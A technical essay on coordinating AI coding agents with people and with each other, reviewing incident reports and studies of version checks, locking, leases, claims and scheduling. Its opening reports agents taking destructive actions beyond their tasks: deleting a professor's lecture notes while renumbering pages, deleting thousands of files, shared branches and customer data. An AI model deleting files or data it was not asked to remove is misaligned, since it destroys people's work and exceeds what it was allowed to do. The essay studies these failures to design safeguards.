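Knowing more about the team would not have prevented some other incidents. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* reports that William Baude, a law professor, asked Claude to renumber some pages and it deleted a year of lecture notes and his current syllabus. He recovered them through Dropbox. The files were his alone, and the task didn't require deleting them. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes a technical error with junctions, which are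 links that make one folder appear inside another.

Anthropic also keeps an internal log of its agents' misbehaviour. In one example, an agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted branches from a shared repository. The agent misread a request rather than the state of the work, but the two errors can be hard to separate. Someone who says "delete the old branches" may be relying on the agent to know which ones a colleague still needs.

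### Why incident reports cannot give rates

Published incidents can't be used to calculate how often agents destroy other people's work, because they provide neither a full count of the failures nor a count of the occasions on which one could have happened. An incident becomes public only if someone notices the damage, blames an agent for it and decides to tell people. Nine lost words in a design document are unlikely to get that far, and near misses like the forced push rarely do, but a missing television season makes international news even when no agent was involved.

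The same number of public reports can fit very different failure rates. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that agents make a million writes to team systems and ten destructive ones become public. If people notice one destructive write in ten and publish one in a hundred of those they notice, there were 10,000 destructive writes, or 1% of the total. If people notice every destructive write and publish half, there were 20, or 0.002%.

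Reports from the people involved usually contain more detail, but these people may have an interest in who gets the blame. In April 2026, Jer Crane, the founder of the software company PocketOS, wrote that an agent had deleted three months of customer data in nine seconds. He blamed the coding tool Cursor and the model Claude Opus, but many readers blamed Crane instead, according to *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* (Baba Aissa, 2026). Counting incidents by cause would mean settling disputes like this one, often without a record of what the agent had read.

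Companies that run agents have much better data, but what they publish can be selective too. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* used a model to grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026. It included only sessions from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data and that its safety system had already flagged for review. The grades can help compare settings within that group, but they don't measure how often an ordinary session ends in harm.

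Team Agent's logs would be a better place to start, because they include the responses that caused no trouble. Researchers could draw a random sample of the 11,000 responses and count how many misjudged the state of the work. They would need help from the teams, because nothing in the log before the agent posted its link would have shown that the poster wasn't ready.

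## Tests of checks made at the moment of writing

In the export example, the agent could have reread the design document just before saving it. Rereading helps a great deal, but somebody can still change the document between the second reading and the save.

### The gap between checking and writing

Suppose colleagues edit a document at random moments, once an hour on average. If edits arrive independently at a rate of λ per hour, the chance of at least one edit in *t* hours is:

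```
1 − e^(−λt)
```

| Time between the agent's last read and its write | Chance that someone edits in between |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 39% |
| 5 minutes | 8% |
| 1 minute | 1.7% |
| 10 seconds | 0.3% |

Rereading ten seconds before saving therefore removes over 99% of the risk, but an agent that saves a thousand documents this way will still overwrite about three edits. Ten seconds may also be too short, because a language model can take a minute or more to write out a long document. Real edits come in bursts, for instance after a meeting or when something breaks, and the agent may be working on the document then for the same reason.

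Rereading can shrink the gap but not close it. To close it, the system that holds the document has to compare versions and save in a single step that nobody else can interrupt. The agent sends its new text together with the version number it read, and the system saves the text only if that number is still current:

```
10:00  agent reads the document              version 7
10:15  colleague saves a 120-second limit    version 8
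10:30  agent saves, expecting version 7      refused, now at version 8
```

*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) points out that web servers and databases have long supported conditional writes like this. It treats the choice of which condition to check as the open question for agents.

### Locking and optimistic control

Database designers have the same problem when many users change the same records. They group reads and writes that belong together into a transaction. Their usual standard, serializability, requires parallel transactions to give a result they could also have given if run one after another. The server case described earlier fails this standard because neither order would have produced its result.

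Locking meets the standard by making people wait. In the classical procedure, two-phase locking, a transaction does the following:

1. Before reading an item, it takes a shared lock, so others can read the item but not change it.
2. Before changing an item, it takes an exclusive lock, which keeps everyone else out.
3. It holds its locks until it has finished.

Under this procedure, the colleague could not have changed the limit at 10:15, because the agent would have held a lock on the document since 10:00. Locking can also cause a deadlock. If the agent and the colleague have both read the document and both want to change it, each has to wait for the other to release a shared lock until the system cancels one party's work.

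Kung and Robinson, in *On Optimistic Methods for Concurrency Control* (1981), proposed doing without locks. They called their methods optimistic because the methods rely on "hoping" that transactions won't conflict, and on backing transactions out when they do. Gribble and Fox's summary, which has the same title, lists the paper's objections to locking: even transactions that only read have to take locks, no general-purpose locking procedure avoids deadlock, and locks may be necessary only in the worst case.

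An optimistic transaction has three phases, which UNSW's *Optimistic Concurrency Control (cont)*, a lecture slide, calls reading, validation and writing:

1. **Reading.** The transaction reads what it needs and makes its changes in a private copy.
2. **Validation.** The system checks whether anyone has since changed what the transaction read.
3. **Writing.** If nobody has, the system puts the changes into the database. Otherwise it discards them and the transaction starts again.

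In snapshot isolation, a related method, each transaction works from the data as it was when the transaction began. The system usually rejects a write only if someone else has changed the same item, which allows an error called write skew. Suppose an export may take up to 30 seconds and the web page waits 120 seconds for it. The colleague sees the page's wait and raises the export limit to 120 seconds. At the same time, the agent sees the old export limit and cuts the page's wait to 30 seconds. Both writes succeed because they change different items, and the page now stops waiting before long exports finish. A stricter version, serializable snapshot isolation, detects this by also tracking what each transaction read.

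### Minutes instead of milliseconds

These methods suit database transactions that finish in milliseconds. Lyu and colleagues argue that they suit agents badly, because an agent can reason for minutes between reading and writing. A lock blocks everyone else for that whole time, and a failed validation throws away the reasoning. Agents also read widely, searching whole repositories or listing every service on a cluster, and each extra item they read is another that must be locked or might change before they write.

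Under the formula above, the chance of failure rises quickly with the number of files an agent reads. Suppose an agent reads 20 files, and someone changes each file once every ten hours on average. Over half an hour, each file has a 5% chance of changing, but the chance that at least one of the 20 changes is 1 − e⁻¹, or 63%. If the agent needs another half-hour attempt after each failure, the job takes 2.7 attempts on average, or more than 80 minutes.

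Optimistic control also requires a transaction to keep its changes private until the system has validated them. An agent can do this with files. But an agent repairing a live cluster has to make a change to see its effect, and an agent can't take back an email it has sent.

### How STORM decides whether to accept a write

*Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (May 2026) presents STORM, a system that puts several coding agents in one shared folder instead of separate worktrees. A manager agent divides the job into tasks and gives each "engineer" agent its own files. The engineers edit through a tool that keeps a version number for every file.

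When an engineer reads a file, it receives the contents and the version number, and STORM records which version it has seen. A write is valid only if everything the engineer has read is still current:

```
for every file g that the agent has read:
    version it saw of g = version of g now
```

This is stricter than checking only the file the agent wants to save. Suppose an engineer reads `limits.py` at version 5 and relies on its 30-second limit while changing `export.py`. If another engineer has since saved version 6 of `limits.py`, STORM rejects the change to `export.py`, even if nobody else has changed that file.

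When STORM refuses an agent's edit, it sends the agent the file's current contents, the changes since the agent last read it, and a list of other files that have changed. The agent keeps its context, so it can adjust the edit without restarting the task. STORM also briefly reserves the file for that agent, because otherwise two agents could keep invalidating each other's attempts.

Version numbers don't explain why someone wrote a line. STORM therefore tells each engineer to put a short comment above every block it adds or changes:

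```
# engineer_1: validate numeric inputs before summing
```

Other engineers have to preserve the comment and the block unless their own task requires changing them. These notes give the reasons that were missing from the edit histories in Mediratta and colleagues' experiments.

### STORM against worktrees and a single agent

The main benchmark, Commit0-Lite, consists of 16 Python projects with their tests intact but much of their code removed. The agents have to write the missing code. In a second benchmark, PaperBench, they write code to reproduce machine-learning papers, and a language model grades it. Teams had four engineers for Commit0-Lite and two for PaperBench.

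The table gives two scores for Commit0-Lite. The project mean counts every project equally, while the pooled score is the percentage of all tests passed, so a few large projects dominate it.

| Model | Setup | Project mean | Pooled tests | PaperBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | One agent | 66.4 | 20.7 | 68.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Worktrees | 63.8 | 24.6 | 72.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | STORM | 82.5 | 46.2 | 74.1 |
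| Qwen 3.6 Plus | One agent | 75.3 | 34.0 | 47.7 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | Worktrees | 57.4 | 16.7 | 51.6 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | STORM | 70.5 | 61.4 | 55.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | One agent | 65.2 | 26.8 | 62.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Worktrees | 44.0 | 18.5 | 55.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | STORM | 63.2 | 32.3 | 66.5 |

STORM beat worktrees in all nine comparisons. It beat the single agent in seven, but with Qwen and DeepSeek the single agent had the higher project mean. Large projects account for much of the difference between the two scores. On Babel, which has thousands of tests, Qwen passed 3.6% of them alone and 74.2% with STORM. On two smaller projects, chardet and imapclient, it passed 99.7% and 100% alone, but 38.8% and 44.6% with STORM.

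The results give one figure per project and no estimate of chance variation, so a lead of a few points may mean little. Qwen's entry for the Jinja project also looks like a copying error, because worktrees and STORM have the same score, cost and time (0%, $2.60 and 744 seconds). The single agent passed 98.8% of Jinja's tests. Without Jinja, STORM would be slightly ahead of the single agent, with a mean of 75.2 against 73.7.

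The single agent also had fewer resources. It could take 100 steps, while STORM's manager could take 50 and each of its four engineers could take 80 per task, with a possible second round. With Claude, the 16 projects cost about $66 for one agent, $212 with worktrees and $292 with STORM. Given STORM's budget, one agent might have closed part of the gap. Comparing STORM with the worktree team is fairer, because both had four engineers.

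### Version checks, shared folders and notes

STORM differs from the worktree setup in three ways: the engineers share a folder, the software checks versions, and the engineers leave notes. Sharing a folder could help even without the version check, because an engineer who opens a file sees everyone's latest code. To measure the effect of the version check alone, the researchers would need to test a team that shares a folder without the check.

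*Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* comes close to such a test in two smaller experiments with Claude on Commit0-Lite. In one, the engineers had only instructions to stay out of each other's files, and in the other, they used STORM without notes.

| Setup | Project mean | Pooled tests |
|---|---|---|
| Worktrees | 63.8 | 24.6 |
| Instructions only | 65.4 | 24.0 |
| STORM without notes | 70.9 | 26.6 |
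| STORM with notes | 82.5 | 46.2 |

Replacing worktrees with instructions made almost no difference. STORM without notes scored 5.5 points higher than instructions alone on the project mean and 2.6 points higher on pooled tests, so the version check contributed roughly that much. Notes added another 11.6 and 19.6 points, respectively. Most of STORM's advantage appeared only when agents left notes, so its headline results are weak evidence for version checks alone.

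Nobody tested notes without version checks, so notes might work just as well alone, or they might depend on the check, which makes an agent reread a file where someone has left a note. The results come from one model, with no estimate of chance variation, so even the order of the first three rows is uncertain.

Some of STORM's failures show that a version check can't ensure that the finished program works. In nearly all the failed runs, STORM had accepted both changes outside the files assigned to a task and changes to the same file from several tasks. Each of these writes was based on current files, but the finished programs still behaved wrongly, lacked functions that other code needed, or passed data in the wrong form.

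An agent can bypass the check by changing a file with a shell command, which STORM notices only afterwards. A colleague using an ordinary code editor would presumably bypass it too. The check also refuses writes unnecessarily when two agents work on unrelated functions in the same file, because each file has a single version number.

### When a stale read does no harm

A strict version check rejects some writes that would have been fine. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) measured how often a stale read changes an agent's decision. Khan took cases from recorded sessions in which one agent read an item before another filled it in, then reran the first agent with the filled-in value.

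The decision changed in all 43 cases where the agent was reviewing a document, and in 18 of 33 where it was acting as an engineer resolving a ticket. It changed in none of the 100 cases where the agent was writing a definition that didn't depend on what it had read, so refusing the write would have discarded good work every time. A language model judged many of these outcomes, and it agreed with a human coder on 59 of 60 sampled outcomes.

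*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* compares several conditions that a system could check:

- Nothing in the whole system has changed.
- Nothing the agent read has changed.
- A particular fact that the write depends on is still true.

If a colleague had only corrected a typo in the design document, either of the first two conditions would have blocked the agent's save. The third could have checked only whether the limit was still 30 seconds, and so allowed the save. But someone has to specify that fact in advance, and an agent that saves the whole document would still erase the typo correction. This kind of condition is safe only when the agent writes just part of the document, for example by adding one paragraph.

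### CoAgent: notifying the agent instead of stopping it

In CoAgent, the system that Lyu and colleagues built, the language model decides whether a change matters. The system works as follows:

1. It ranks the agents before they start. The final result has to match what would have happened if they had worked one at a time in that order.
2. Each write takes effect immediately, and the tool that makes it prepares a way to undo it.
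3. When an agent changes something that a lower-priority agent has read, the system sends the latter a notice with the new value. That agent decides whether its plan depended on the old value and redoes only the affected steps.
4. If writes arrive out of order, the system undoes them and reapplies them in the right order.

The ranking prevents an endless loop of notices. Suppose *x* and *y* are both 8, agent A has to set *x* to half of *y*, and agent B has to set *y* to half of *x*. If each agent were notified of every change the other made, they would keep halving forever. If A ranks first, *x* becomes 4, *y* becomes 2, and A receives no notice of B's change. An irreversible action, such as sending an email, has to wait until every higher-priority agent has finished.

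Lyu and colleagues designed ten pairs of office and server tasks to conflict, and ran each pair ten times under each method, using the small model DeepSeek V4 Flash. They counted a run as correct if its result matched what the agents would have produced by working one after the other, in either order.

| Method | Speed compared with one at a time | Token cost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination | About 1.5× | About the same | 13% of runs correct |
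| Locking | 1.04× | Higher | 0.81 deadlocks per run |
| Optimistic control | 0.93× | 1.83× | 0.95 restarts per run |
| CoAgent | 1.4× | 1.15× | About 5% less often correct than one at a time |

The server case was one of the ten pairs. The agents took 50.2 seconds working one at a time. With locking, they deadlocked, one had to start over, and they took 53.1 seconds. Under optimistic control, agent B's opening scan had read the whole cluster, so each of A's repairs invalidated B's work. B discarded about 32 seconds of it, and the pair took 63.7 seconds. With CoAgent, they took 32.8 seconds. B received a notice that the service's version had changed, checked it, and corrected the trial copy with one command.

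In 5 of the 100 CoAgent runs, an agent received a notice and misjudged whether it mattered. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the agents that didn't reread a file after an alert did much worse. CoAgent's notices included the new value, which may have helped, although the models and tasks also differed.

Every pair of tasks conflicted by design, so the results for locking and optimistic control are close to a worst case. Optimistic control also restarted the whole task after a conflict, whereas STORM rejects one write and leaves the agent's context intact. The 1.83× cost therefore doesn't apply to STORM.

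The harder problem for a team that includes people is that CoAgent requires every action to go through tools that declare what they read, what they change and, where possible, how to undo the change. A colleague editing a document in her browser uses none of these tools, and she would probably not accept software that undid and reordered her edits to fit a ranking.

### Working out what an agent has read

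To check everything an agent has read, a system needs a list of those items. STORM gets this list from its own file tool. *S-Bus* (Khan, 2026), by the same researcher as the study of stale reads, describes a server that builds the list from ordinary web requests. Whenever an agent fetches a shared item, the server logs the agent, the item and the version. When the agent saves its work, the server rejects the save if any other item logged for that agent has since changed.

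In Khan's example, several agents are fixing a bug and share a description of the database. Two of them read that it uses PostgreSQL, then another agent switches it to SQLite for testing. Without a check, the first two would save work written for the wrong database. The S-Bus server refuses their changes, and they fetch the description again.

In 8,400 steps by GPT-4o mini agents, only 26.1% of references to shared items came with a fetch in the same step. For the rest, the agents relied on the conversation so far. The server keeps earlier fetches in its log, though, and over a session the log contained 99.8% of the items that agents said they had used. This figure is rough, because a person who checked a sample found that 49% of the reported uses were not genuine. The server also can't log anything that reaches an agent by another route, such as a chat message pasted into its instructions.

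Khan then had four agents plan a data pipeline, with each agent writing one part and reading all four. Without the check, 590 of 639 saves relied on an outdated version of another part. With it, none of 638 did, as the design guarantees. The check refused about 15 saves per run, or roughly one for every save that succeeded. Khan didn't measure whether the check improved the plans.

Two other S-Bus experiments suggest that the check doesn't automatically improve results. When each agent wrote to its own item, a language model judged all 600 results coherent, 300 with the check and 300 without. When four agents wrote to the same item, the model found contradictions in all 90 results with the check and in 77 of 90 without. The check made agents retry, so more of their contributions survived, and those contributions disagreed with one another. Without the check, three quarters of the contributions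 were lost, which removed some of the contradictions. Nobody has compared the model's judgments with people's on this task, but the result is plausible because preserving everyone's edits doesn't make those edits consistent.

Retrying can also fail when many agents compete. With 16 agents writing to one item, about 86% of attempts conflicted. If attempts are independent, an agent allowed five attempts has only a 54% chance of saving its work, and it needs 20 for a 95% chance. A team with a few people and one or two agents should rarely see this much competition.

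### No control, locking and snapshot isolation compared

Khan's June 2026 study of concurrency anomalies also compared three ways of running the same agents. In 900 sessions, GPT-4o agents either edited and reviewed a document, planned and carried out a task, or handled a ticket in three stages. The table gives the percentage of sessions in which an agent read an item, another agent changed it, and the first agent then finished its step using the old value.

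| Method | Edit and review | Plan and execute | Ticket triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 100% | 0% | 33% |
| Locking | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Snapshot isolation | 0% | 0% | 3% |

These rates reflect how Khan designed the tasks. In the editing task, for instance, both agents had to read the document before either wrote to it. Locking and snapshot isolation both prevented stale results there by dropping the reviewer's change in every session, so a zero in the table can mean that the change never reached the document. In a team, the agent would have to redo the dropped change or tell someone about it.

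The remaining 3% occurred because this version of snapshot isolation checked an agent's earlier reads only when the agent wrote something. An agent read the first version of a ticket and handed the case on without writing anything. The reporter then updated the ticket, but the software had no write to refuse. Software that also validates steps that only read closes this gap. The same thing could happen to an agent that reads a ticket and answers a colleague in chat, because the chat system has no information about the ticket's version.

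Snapshot isolation added little cost. Average costs were about the same as with no control, although a comparison of matched sessions found about 8% more tokens on the planning task. Locking raised the cost of ticket triage by 62% with GPT-4o and 124% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a further experiment with GPT-4o mini, Khan varied how often agents conflicted and found a nearly straight line:

```
extra tokens ≈ 108% × share of attempts refused
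```

Each refusal therefore cost about one extra generation. If the system refused one attempt in five, token use would rise by about 22%.

This overhead looks much lower than what Lyu and colleagues found for optimistic control, but the results are compatible. In both studies, the overhead of a conflict depended on how much work it discarded. Khan's agents usually lost one short generation, while an agent in Lyu and colleagues' study lost all its work on the task so far. An agent that writes in small steps and keeps its context after a refusal loses less work in a conflict.

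Khan also looked for these failures in existing systems. A program that detects stale reads found none in 600 recorded sessions from other multi-agent systems, but few of those sessions had agents reading and writing a shared item. In a live test of Letta, a system that lets agents share a block of memory, four agents tried to add a line at the same time in each of six rounds, and 18 of the 24 lines disappeared. Lines are lost this way when every agent saves the whole block, because the last save replaces the earlier ones. Letta's documentation warns about this and advises giving each agent its own section.

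### Which failures a version check catches

In the export example, a version check on the design document would have preserved the colleague's 120-second limit. Version checks would not have prevented the duplicate fix, because the ticket hadn't changed and the agent's pull request didn't replace anything.

| Failure | Check only the item being saved | Check everything the agent has read |
|---|---|---|
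| Lost update | Catches it | Catches it |
| Stale read of another item | Misses it | Catches it if the system knows the agent read that item |
| Semantic conflict | Misses most | Catches some |
| Duplicate work | Usually misses it | Misses it unless the colleague's work changed something the agent had read |
| Unrecorded intention or decision | Misses it | Misses it |

Whether a broad check catches a semantic conflict depends on who writes first. In the earlier example, the colleague makes `file_type` a required input to the export function while the agent adds a call without it. When both work in one folder, the check rejects the agent's call if the agent has read the function and the colleague saves first. If the agent saves first and the colleague has never opened the file with the new call, her change passes. If her change instead exists only on her laptop, the check has nothing to compare.

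A refusal also protects a colleague's edit only if the agent responds sensibly. An agent could fetch version 8 of the design document, paste its old text over it and save again with the correct version number. The check would pass, and the 120-second limit would still be gone. STORM makes this mistake less likely by returning the differences, so the agent can see what it would erase.

A version check can reveal duplicate work if the colleague has recorded that she is doing it. If she had assigned the ticket to herself at 10:05, a check that covered the ticket would have stopped the agent's pull request at 10:30, but the agent would already have worked on the fix for half an hour. The agent would have avoided that work only if she had claimed the ticket before it started and it had looked for a claim first.

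## Tests of claiming work before starting it

A version check accepts two correct fixes for the same bug if they are in different files, and it runs only after the agent has done the work. Preventing duplicate work therefore requires a check before the work begins. The usual method is a claim, a visible record that a particular person or agent is doing a particular piece of work. For example, someone might assign themselves a ticket or write "taking the export bug" in chat.

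### How a claim works

An agent that uses claims follows these steps:

1. It searches for work on the same problem, including claims, open pull requests and published branches.
2. If it finds none, it records who will do what.
3. It checks other claims again if the work spreads to something new.
4. It renews its claim while it is still working.
5. It releases the claim when it finishes or gives up.

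The colleague's claim at 9:00 might have looked like this:

```
work:     exports fail for the largest customers
who:      (her name)
touches:  export code
expires:  13:00 unless renewed
```

Two agents can both search at 10:00, find nothing and claim the same ticket a few seconds later, so the software that stores the claims has to accept one and refuse the other. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini describes using Git for this when 16 agents wrote a compiler together. Each agent claimed a task by adding a small file to a shared folder. If two agents tried to claim the same task, Git forced the second to choose another.

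Agents that claim work by chat message can still duplicate each other's work. *AgentRoom* (Cho and Lee, 2026) describes a run in which two agents posted their claims at the same moment and neither noticed the clash. The result passed no tests. All seven runs with a claim tool that returned an error when claims clashed succeeded, but only two chat runs were available for comparison. An agent can also miss a claim that its partner posted well in advance. *Stateless Language Agents* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports that two agents built the same feature separately, then overlapped again on the next one, even though one of them had posted a note claiming it.

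How reliable a claim has to be depends on what happens when it fails. Kleppmann (2016) distinguishes locks that save effort from locks that protect data. When a lock meant to save effort fails, two workers do the same job, which usually wastes little effort, but when a lock meant to protect data fails, someone may lose data. By this reasoning, an ordinary assignee field is good enough for preventing most duplicate work, even if it occasionally fails, but protecting the design document still requires a version check.

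### Leases and fencing tokens

A claim should expire, because its owner may crash or forget about it. In *Leases*, Gray and Cheriton (1989) proposed time-limited rights for keeping copies of shared files consistent. When a machine fails, the others are delayed but lose no data, and short leases keep the delay small.

Suppose an agent's lease on a ticket lasts 30 minutes and the agent renews it every 10. If the agent crashes, the ticket stays blocked for another 20 to 30 minutes, or 25 on average. A shorter lease would free the ticket sooner, but would be more likely to run out while the agent was busy with a long test. Software could renew the lease automatically while the agent was running, but it would also renew the lease of an agent stuck in a loop.

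A worker whose lease has expired may not know it. Kleppmann's solution is a fencing token, a number that increases each time someone takes the lease and that accompanies every write. Here is his example, with agents as the workers:

```
agent 1 takes the lease              token 33
agent 1 stalls and its lease expires
agent 2 takes the lease              token 34
agent 2 writes with token 34         accepted
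agent 1 resumes, writes with 33      refused
```

Checking the time just before writing still leaves a gap between the check and the write, as rereading a document does. The network could also delay the write until after the lease expired. Kleppmann cites a GitHub incident in which the network delayed data for about 90 seconds.

The system that stores the work has to compare the tokens, and it can compare only those it has received, so it would accept agent 1's late write if that arrived before agent 2's first. A version check would then stop agent 2 from unknowingly overwriting it. Fencing also doesn't recover the time agent 1 spent on work that agent 2 has since taken over.

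Agents can be careless with locks. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin describes an early experiment at Cursor in which agents of equal rank chose tasks from a shared file, which they had to lock before updating. Some agents kept the lock too long, forgot to release it or changed the file without it. Twenty agents got through about as much work as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting. *Towards self-driving codebases*, also by Lin, reports that more prompting didn't help. Removing the lock and refusing outdated writes made the system more robust, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks. These are one company's observations of models from around the start of 2026, with no measured comparison, but they suggest that software should handle locking and expiry instead of relying on agents to remember them.

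### Strict and flexible claims

The *Claim Plane* system enforces claims. Before coding starts, each agent, or a planner acting for it, declares which version of the code it is working from and which parts it expects to change, sometimes down to a range of lines. The software compares this declaration with every active claim. It can let the work proceed, confine two agents to separate parts of a file, make one wait, or reject the declaration.

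An agent can also list parts it might need to change. The software reserves these only when the agent first tries to edit one, and it compares the claims again at that point. It blocks edits to anything the agent hasn't declared. The design includes leases and fencing tokens, but it cannot stop anyone from editing files outside the system.

The August 2026 study of *Claim Plane* used 30 pairs of features from CooperBench, half of them labelled as likely to conflict and half as clean. One model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, wrote all the declarations in advance, and another, DeepSeek V4 Flash, wrote the code. The study ran each pair three times under each of four policies, for 360 runs in total:

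- **No claims:** both agents work in parallel.
- **Strict claims:** the software reserves everything in the declaration at the start.
- **Flexible claims:** the software reserves only the definite parts at the start.
- **In turn:** one agent always finishes before the other begins.

A run succeeded if both features worked and the combined code passed its checks.

| Policy | All runs succeeded | Likely to conflict | Clean | Ran in sequence |
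|---|---|---|---|---|
| No claims | 23.3% | 6.7% | 40.0% | 0% |
| Strict claims | 50.0% | 60.0% | 40.0% | 96.7% |
| Flexible claims | 22.2% | 33.3% | 11.1% | 40.0% |
| In turn | 50.0% | 60.0% | 40.0% | 100% |

Strict claims more than doubled the success rate, and the whole gain came from pairs that were likely to conflict. But the software found an overlap in 29 of the 30 pairs, so the agents worked one at a time in almost every run. Simply having them take turns worked equally well. Producing the declarations raised the estimated cost of a strict run to almost four times that of taking turns. Strict claims didn't save time either, with runs taking an estimated 188 seconds, compared with 181 for taking turns.

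CooperBench features are designed to touch the same code, so this test is close to a worst case for strict claims. A team whose tickets involve different parts of a product could work on more of them in parallel. The size of the gain is uncertain because the 30 pairs come from only seven tasks. The 95% interval for the improvement over no claims runs from 9.6 to 60 percentage points.

### Predicting which code will change

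Flexible claims let most of the clean pairs run in parallel, but the software blocked 46 of the 90 runs when an agent tried to edit something it hadn't declared. All 20 successful runs were among the 44 that weren't blocked, so 45% of those succeeded. Blocking seems to explain the low overall success rate more than poor coding does.

In 45 of the 46 blocked runs, the declaration named the file but not the lines the agent tried to change. Fifteen of these edits were within ten lines of a declared range, and the other 30 were further away. The planner was good at predicting which files would change but poor at predicting which lines.

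Reserving whole files would have allowed 45 of those edits, but it would also have made more pairs wait for each other. A declaration has to be broad enough to cover the work and narrow enough to let others continue, and this planner's declarations didn't do both. Its task may have been easier than usual, because the study used the locations of the correct solutions to choose the code that agents saw at the start. But one model was predicting another's edits, and an agent that explores the code before declaring its own scope might do better.

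People can't fully predict what their work will involve either. At 9:00, the colleague probably didn't know that she would change the design document at 10:15. She could still have named the export bug in her claim, which was all the agent needed to avoid a duplicate fix. She could have added the document later, and an agent could likewise widen its claim as its work grows. The study recommends letting agents amend their claims and go through the check again, but it tested only a version that stopped them.

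Like the other CooperBench experiments, it didn't measure duplicate work.

### AgentRoom and automatic merging

Cho and Lee's AgentRoom comes closer to the problem of duplicate work. Its agents receive the same large task and have to divide it among themselves. They work in a shared folder and have tools for claiming and releasing files, posting messages and seeing what others are doing. An agent can't claim a file that another agent already holds, but it can still edit a file without claiming it.

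The folder uses a conflict-free replicated data type, or CRDT, to combine simultaneous edits. The software records each insertion and deletion in a form that it can apply in any order, so that all copies with the same set of edits end up identical. This keeps everyone's text but doesn't ensure that the text makes sense. If the colleague replaces "30" with "120" while the agent replaces it with "60", a CRDT that merges individual characters could produce this:

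```
Exports stop after 12060 seconds.
```

In the main experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents had ten minutes to build a financial ledger of at least 15 files. An AI judge, also Sonnet 4.6, scored the results from 0 to 1. Cho and Lee later ran the saved programs and counted how many of ten basic functions worked, such as creating an account or rejecting an unbalanced transaction. The two measures cover slightly different sets of runs.

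| Setup | Judge's score | Working functions, of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents in sequence: analysis, design, coding | 0.333 | 1.46 |
| Two agents in separate folders, files combined afterwards | 0.456 | 1.00 |
| One agent | 0.544 | 3.67 |
| Two agents, shared folder only | 0.575 | 4.91 |
| Shared folder and instructions to collaborate | 0.588 | 4.70 |
| Shared folder, instructions and room tools | 0.669 | 5.06 |

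Cho and Lee attribute the gain to claiming files, announcing progress and querying the room's state, and not to the CRDT. Adding these tools raised the judge's score by 0.081, which supports their view, but a difference this small could be chance. The count of working functions goes against their view, since the shared folder alone accounts for 1.24 of the 1.39 functions that AgentRoom gained over one agent. With a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, even the judge's scores barely differed between the shared folder (0.657) and the full system (0.662).

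The full system clearly did better than a setup with separate folders, in which one agent's file replaced the other's if both had the same name. The two setups differed in both folders and tools, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of claiming work. Two agents also used about twice as much computing as one, which explains part of the full system's advantage over a single agent.

The judge's assessments are weak evidence for the stronger conclusion. It never ran the code, and it was given at most 4 kilobytes of each file and 30 kilobytes in total. Two other models ranked a sample of the runs similarly, but that doesn't show that any of the three could distinguish working programs from broken ones.

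Strict enforcement could also be harmful. In one logged run, an agent found a bug in a teammate's file that was blocking all the tests, fixed one line and apologised. In another, an agent wrote a file that a teammate had claimed more than four minutes earlier but still not created. Across 65 runs of the ledger task, the average score was 0.67 for runs that included changes to unclaimed files and 0.58 for those that didn't. This is only a correlation, but it gives no sign that following the claim rules more closely produced better programs.

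Claims on files can also fail to prevent duplicate work. In an extra run in another programming language, the agents defined the same four sets of values in two files, with slight differences. Claims on the two files could not have prevented this, but a claim on the job of defining those values might have.

### Scheduling work instead of warning people

*Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (Muku, 2026) argues that agents work too fast for warnings to help, because by the time software detects one agent's edit and warns another, the second has often written conflicting code. Muku proposes scheduling the work in advance. A planner receives a list of the files each job will change and the code each job relies on. It separates jobs that would change the same file and ensures each change merges before any work that depends on it.

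Muku's benchmark, NP-Bench, compares this planner with late warnings and with no coordination. In nine scripted scenarios, work combined successfully in one without coordination, four with warnings and all nine with the planner. The script made simulated agents avoid a conflict if they received a warning in time or a new assignment from the planner, so these results follow from the assumed timing and don't show how agents behave.

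In the more informative live test, one agent changed an invoice field from `amount`, in dollars, to `amountCents`, in cents, while another wrote code to add up invoices. With Claude Opus 4.8, the combined program worked in none of the 15 runs without coordination, none of the 15 with a warning, and all 15 with the planner. With the planner, it also worked in all five runs using GPT-5-Codex and three of five using Claude Haiku 4.5.

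However, the warning said only that a teammate might be editing something, while the planner gave the agent the new field and told it to write code for the changed version. The early message worked better than the late one, but it also contained the missing fact, so the experiment can't show whether timing or content made the difference. Muku acknowledges this and leaves testing a detailed but late warning to future work. The planner also depended on a person listing each job's scope correctly, which the declarations in *Claim Plane* suggest is difficult. In a separate test, all five agents stayed within their assigned scope, but they only had to leave one file alone.

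### Teams whose people do not follow a schedule

The timing argument is weaker when one party is a person. Suppose a colleague makes a relevant edit at a random moment while an agent is working, and the agent writes its result at the end. If the agent works for *T* seconds and a warning takes *d* seconds to reach it, the chance that the warning arrives before the write is:

```
1 − d/T     (or zero if d is longer than T)
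```

| Agent's working time | Warning takes 10 seconds | Warning takes 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 45 seconds | 78% | 0% |
| 5 minutes | 97% | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 99% | 97% |

So warnings are often too late for a very short task but usually early enough for a long one, if the agent reads them as it works. In the export example, an alert about the 10:15 edit could have reached the agent well before it saved the document at 10:30. Muku also accepts that warnings are useful to people who work over hours. Warning the agent early matters more for duplicate work, because a warning can save only the time the agent hasn't yet spent. A claim in the tracker at 9:00 could have saved all the time spent on the duplicate.

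A schedule would have helped only if it had included the colleague's work. Like the developers Grinter studied, she started fixing a bug when she saw it, without waiting for anyone to assign it. Lin found that agents couldn't easily adjust to new problems when a planner had set out all the work in advance, so Cursor moved to planners that keep creating tasks as the work develops.

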